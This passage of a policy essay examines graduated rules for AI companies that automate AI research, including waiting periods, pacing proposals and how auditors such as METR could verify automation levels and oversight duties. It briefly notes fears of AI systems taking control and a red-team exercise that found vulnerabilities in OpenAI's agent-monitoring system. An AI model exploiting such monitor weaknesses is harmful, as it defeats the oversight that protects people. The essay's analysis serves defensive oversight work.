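Anthropic's own version is much shorter. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work may continue. This delay would allow up to 26 rounds a year, far more than any company could manage now. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

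How much a wait slows research depends on how often new models appear. If a company finished one every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for about 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75%. Research would continue with the previous model in the meantime, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. The wait would therefore slow research most when a new model was a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it.

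Two weeks is very little time for outsiders to study a model. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of Anthropic's progress, which is a different task but gives some idea of how long careful outside work takes. A 90-day wait would leave time for an assessment that long, but a 60-day wait would be enough only if the assessors had more staff or started before the model was finished.

The phrase "significantly greater" is open to the small-step objection, because a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none of them had to wait. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and it isn't obvious which of them would have counted. Anthropic's voluntary wait is worded more strictly and covers every model that advances the frontier. A law could close the loophole by comparing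 each new model with the last one that had completed its full wait.

The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful, and a company in a hurry would have a strong incentive to call such work alignment.

Amodei's other hard trigger is closer to the shortfall rule. An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and would block the training or deployment of any model that was too capable for its safeguards. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, for this role. The agency could act even if a model posed no imminent danger, and the company would no longer judge its own shortfall.

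### Moving resources instead of stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. The word was vague. The writer Daniel Eth, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine unless you can turn it off. Another commenter there said they had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

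Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP) tried to turn the employees' request into a policy. Under their plan, a company that exceeds a threshold would shift resources away from its riskiest research. Some of the computing power and staff could go to serving existing models to customers and building new applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The rest could go to research that would make further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for them.

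This threshold is a hard trigger for a moderate response, which is probably its main advantage. A company that has to stop training loses money while its chips stand idle. A company that uses the same chips to serve paying customers instead may earn more in the short run, so it would have less reason to argue that it was still below the threshold. The extra revenue could, however, pay for more chips and a faster return to the research it had given up.

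IFP also hopes thresholds could unite people who disagree about the future. Some opponents of pacing think AI research will never speed up dramatically, so they would lose little by agreeing to a threshold they don't expect anyone to reach. In the summer, the evidence was mixed enough that either view was reasonable. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while separate benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August.

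IFP doesn't name the thresholds in its plan. It leaves open which activities to cover, whether the government should influence where the resources go, and how much time policymakers would have to decide if progress stayed exponential. It recommends an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability. It also says that a deliberately paced form of automated research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

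### Too weak, or too strict

People who want a ban object to that possibility. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called Amodei's proposed waiting periods "too fast". He said that nothing in the proposal would prevent progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities) and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

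Häggström quantifies the complaint. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI systems from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and waiting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to between 360 and 540. Häggström finds both totals inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only sensible course is to stop the car. His number of generations is a guess, but the calculation is a fair reminder that a wait postpones a danger without removing it, so its value depends on what people learn during the delay.

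Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. A system that approves models case by case could then amount to "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The same objection applies to the shortfall trigger, because if nobody knows how much oversight is enough at 50% automation, a company can meet the schedule in full and still be unsafe.

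Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. That draft would have restricted the government's power to block models except when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger, a limit Amodei now says he doesn't want.

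Opponents of any limit worry mostly about foreign rivals and domestic officials. Hot Air argues that the rules would bind only American companies while Chinese ones continued, and that they would protect the established laboratories from competition. Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every wait delayed a new generation of models by its full length, 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead in two generations, and 60-day waits would use up a twelve-month lead in six. The actual loss would be smaller because research would continue with older models. Amodei would also tighten export controls on China to protect the lead.

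Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself, complaining that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. Westover and Sheffield want much stricter rules than Le Pogam does, but they too doubt that an agency could be trusted to decide which models are safe. A 90-day waiting period would require the least judgment from such an agency, though somebody would still have to decide which models were enough of an advance to trigger it.

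## Could outsiders verify that a company is meeting a sliding scale?

A waiting period is fairly easy to check, because an outsider needs little more than the date on which a company finished a model and the date on which it began using it for research. A graduated schedule is harder. An outsider might want to check:

- whether the company is above or below a given line
- the exact value of the measure, such as the share of research that AI leads
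- whether the company is carrying out the duties it owes at that value.

### Why the exact value is the hardest to check

Suppose an auditor can pick research tasks at random and rate each one, and the company accepts the ratings. If AI leads 5% of the company's tasks, a sample of 30 would usually be enough to show that the share is below a 25% threshold. The auditor would probably find three or fewer AI-led tasks, a result that would occur only about 4% of the time if AI led 25% of tasks.

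Finding the exact value takes far more work. At a company near 26%, the auditor would need about 300 tasks to get within five percentage points and about 7,400 to get within one. Under the invented reporting schedule, which calls for a report every 30 days at 26%, a five-point error could mean anything from 21 to 42 days. A one-point error would mean 28 to 32 days. (A line is cheap to check only from a distance. At 24%, the auditor would again need thousands of tasks to show that the company was below 25%.)

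Sampling also requires a complete list of tasks, which is close to a plan of the company's research. If the company left its most automated projects off the list, the measured level of automation would be too low, so the auditor has to see nearly everything to know that nothing is missing. An inspector can check compliance with many other duties without learning what the research is about, for example by seeing whether a report arrived on time or whether the machines that hold the weights are isolated.

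Data on the pace of progress is even more sensitive than data on the AI-led share, because measuring the pace takes test scores for unreleased models and figures on training and algorithms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

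### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of how much an outsider can check. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, but thezvi reproduces METR's summary, which includes:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- the history of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the computing power used for training
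- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- staff surveys on productivity, broken down by team
- code volume, and spending on AI agents over time
- internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about fifteen interviews, limited to agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. The two Anthropic researchers whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject also spent a good deal of time helping METR, collecting data and doing some of the analysis.

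METR relied heavily on Anthropic's goodwill. A high estimate brought few new duties, so Anthropic had little to lose from one. If each extra tenth on the estimate had required more reviewers and reports, the company would have had a reason to hand over data slowly and call more topics sensitive.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic let METR state its broadest conclusions freely but cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says it has described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The same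 rights applied to METR's review of the August Risk Report.

Readers therefore know METR's overall judgement, roughly what kinds of evidence it saw, and which findings rest on hidden evidence. METR concedes that they can't weigh that evidence, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions (the passage appears in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

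NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. A duty that follows the exact value needs that precision. On the straight-line schedule from 1 to 3, METR's published range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace corresponds to anything from 15% to 100% of the full duty. Without the redactions, the range would have been only somewhat narrower, since METR's staff still disagreed after seeing all the evidence.

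Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. McCandlish, the co-founder who responded to the report, added that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it, and so worsen the risks METR worries about. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

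This is a good reason to hide how Anthropic became faster, but a weaker reason to hide how fast it has become, and METR was able to publish the figure of 1.9. Much of the evidence readers would need to check that figure would probably also reveal something about the methods. Commercial interest and safety are both reasons to withhold such information, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a particular redaction.

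Six weeks before METR's report came out, one of METR's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, argued for a higher standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that the public should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell the competent ones from the lenient ones, and companies can get away with hiring the lenient ones. Cotra also points out that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly through public reports, so secrecy also harms safety. That harm is probably smaller for the material Anthropic cut, if most of it concerns what makes research faster.

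Cotra also doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' safety claims are too general to confirm or disprove. A graduated schedule would partly fix this, because an auditor could disprove a specific claim such as "AI leads 26% of our research." Judging whether the duties attached to 26% are enough to prevent a disaster would still require the basic science that Cotra finds missing.

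### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. The first arrangement, announced on 15 October, is again with METR, though McCandlish describes it as separate from the assessment of pace.

METR's terms look better. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

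Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the models) stay off limits to evaluators. To check the AI-led share, evaluators mostly need records of who did which work, and most of those records are still available. Records of architecture work may be an exception. If evaluators can't see them, they can't rate that work, and a high AI-led share there would matter more than in most other areas.

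Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Reports that need approval are of little use for enforcing a duty, because the company could withhold unfavourable ones.

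It is also hard to ensure that reviewers are independent. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Both companies also choose who reviews them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR goes further, taking no payment and relying on donations. It has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access.

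Six people is also a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. This was a quick comment from a vendor, but a rough calculation gives it some support. Six people have about 78 person-weeks in a quarter, and repeating METR's October assessment every quarter would use about 27 of them, leaving two-thirds for everything else, including security, monitoring, incidents and the Risk Reports.

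Krell would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Adding them would itself be a graduated duty, and anyone could check it by counting the evaluators.

### Every company reports a different number

If a schedule applied to several companies, their figures would have to be comparable, and at present they aren't. In the same week of September, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26% of its research, and OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News reported both and noted that the industry has no common standard for disclosure. OpenAI has since published figures on AI research, but not automation levels.

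If a regulator applied the invented reporting schedule to whatever figure each company published, Anthropic's 26% would require a report every 30 days. OpenAI's 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, taken at face value, would count as 85% and require a report every 12 hours. OpenAI would have to report 60 times as often as Anthropic, even though nobody knows which company has automated more.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a minimum federal reporting standard. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force that would quickly write a first version. Every company would report its automation levels for the same list of research tasks, how well people still review AI's work, and which decisions people still make.

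Companies could send the reports to the government directly and in confidence, or include them in the safety documents that state laws already require. Independent assessors, government staff or both would then examine them. Pistillo and colleagues don't expect voluntary arrangements to be enough in the long run, and they cite the redactions in METR's assessment as a reason.

Confidential reporting would address much of Anthropic's objection, because rivals would not see the details. But the public would have to rely on officials' judgement, as it now relies on METR's, and officials would need enough expertise to notice a misleading figure. thezvi, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full, roughly 100-page report. A subpoena could establish what happened in 2026, but a sliding scale needs a new figure every month or quarter.

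Even with a standard list of tasks, each company would decide where "AI collaborates" ends and "AI leads" begins. A company that drew that boundary more strictly, and so reported a share ten points lower for the same work, would have to file half as many reports. A regulator could test for this by having every company's rater classify the same sample records. If one rater found 30 AI-led tasks in 100 and another found 20, the regulator would know roughly how much of the gap between the companies' published figures came from their raters. The records could be old or invented, so no company would have to reveal current work. The regulator would have to change them often, or companies would tune their raters to the test.

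The Apollo proposal covers only reporting. It would supply the measure for a graduated schedule, but not the rules for what a company must do when its measured automation rises.

### What existing rules would supply

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to give specific information about how much AI research they have handed to AI, or to let government assessors or embedded evaluators examine this. Company documents about individual models don't provide this information either, because they describe a model at its public release rather than how the company organises its research.

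| Rule or proposal | Status | What outsiders would get | Automation figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law; New York's takes effect in January 2027 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, or safety and security protocols | Not specifically required |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Commitment by the companies that signed | Safety reports on models, for the EU's AI Office | Not specifically required |
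| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary pledge | Independent outside auditors or evaluators | Not from the pledge on auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed federal law | Safety frameworks and independent verification organisations | Not specifically required |
| California Government Operations Agency | Recommendation | Compulsory reports of automation levels | Yes |
| Apollo Research's standard | Proposal | Automation levels by type of task, and tests of human review | Yes, in detail |

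The recommendation from California's Government Operations Agency comes closest to what a graduated schedule needs. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as a mandate for reporting similar to Anthropic's. If it closely followed Anthropic's disclosure, each company would report one company-wide share, with no breakdown by line of research. It would still put every company on the same scale, and a company would presumably face more serious consequences for reporting a false figure to the state than for publishing one in a blog post. But it is only a recommendation, and Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September to draft stronger ones on AI safety, so the state's final position may differ.

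The White House accord could provide auditors to check such a figure. Anthropic, which signed it, says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge would complement the Californian recommendation, but the accord is voluntary, and a company is most likely to leave it when an auditor is about to report a finding that would cost the company money.

Two federal bills would create emergency powers that officials could hardly use without knowing what is happening inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to these companies in grave circumstances, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Pistillo and colleagues suggest one possible signal, a sudden rise in the time staff take to review and fix the problems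 their monitors flag.

### Checking the duties and leaving the measure rough

A regulator could accept an approximate figure for automation and focus on checking that companies have the safeguards required at that level. This would need less access than measuring automation precisely, and evaluators have already shown that parts of this checking work.

In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise took about six person-weeks, compared with about 27 for METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. The two jobs are not equivalent, since finding some vulnerabilities doesn't prove that the rest of the system is sound. But the attackers didn't need to agree on a baseline year or on which models to count, and OpenAI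 could start fixing the vulnerabilities at once.

Records with timestamps make other duties easy to check. Anthropic says that when its staff review a transcript, they almost always do so within a week of its creation. An auditor could confirm this by comparing creation and review dates, without reading the transcripts. The same records would show how few of the flagged transcripts staff review. Auditors could also test the quality of the reviews, much as American regulators test medical laboratories. Regulators require laboratories to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, and laboratories that don't do so face sanctions. Planting flaws in AI agents' work would similarly test whether reviewers catch them.

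Checking that a company devotes a required share of its computing power to safety would be harder than it looks, even though this seemed the easiest oversight duty to scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power went to safety at Anthropic, but that the check was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic treats information on computing power as commercially sensitive, which may be why. An evaluator could get around this by publishing only whether the company had met the required share.

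The more basic problem is that the size of each duty depends on the measured level of automation. A company at 36% that claimed to be at 26% would send a report every 30 days instead of every 15, and an auditor who looked only at the reports would find them all on time. Auditing the duties can catch a company that fails to carry them out, but it would not reveal that a company had understated its automation.

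Wide bands would make verification easier. If duties changed only at 10% and 50%, a random sample of about 60 tasks would usually be enough to place a company at 26% in the middle band, compared with the 300 needed to estimate its level within five points. Private interviews of the kind METR has asked for could catch gross understatement, since researchers know whether they still run their own experiments. But wide bands would bring back the cliff effect at 10% and 50%.

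Where possible, it would be better to tie the duty to something countable than to an estimate of automation. Suppose a company must have people review one in every hundred consequential changes that AI agents make. At 10,000 such changes a month it must review 100, and at 50,000 it must review 500. The auditor needs only the logs of changes and reviews, which the company keeps anyway, and nobody has to decide whether AI "leads" 26% or 36% of the research. The auditor could check how the company decided which changes were consequential by sampling the ones it left out.

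This works for duties to review what AI has done, but not for security projects that take years, because a company has to begin those before there is any activity to count. The regulator still needs a forecast of automation for those projects, and the forecast's accuracy is limited by how much access the forecasters have.
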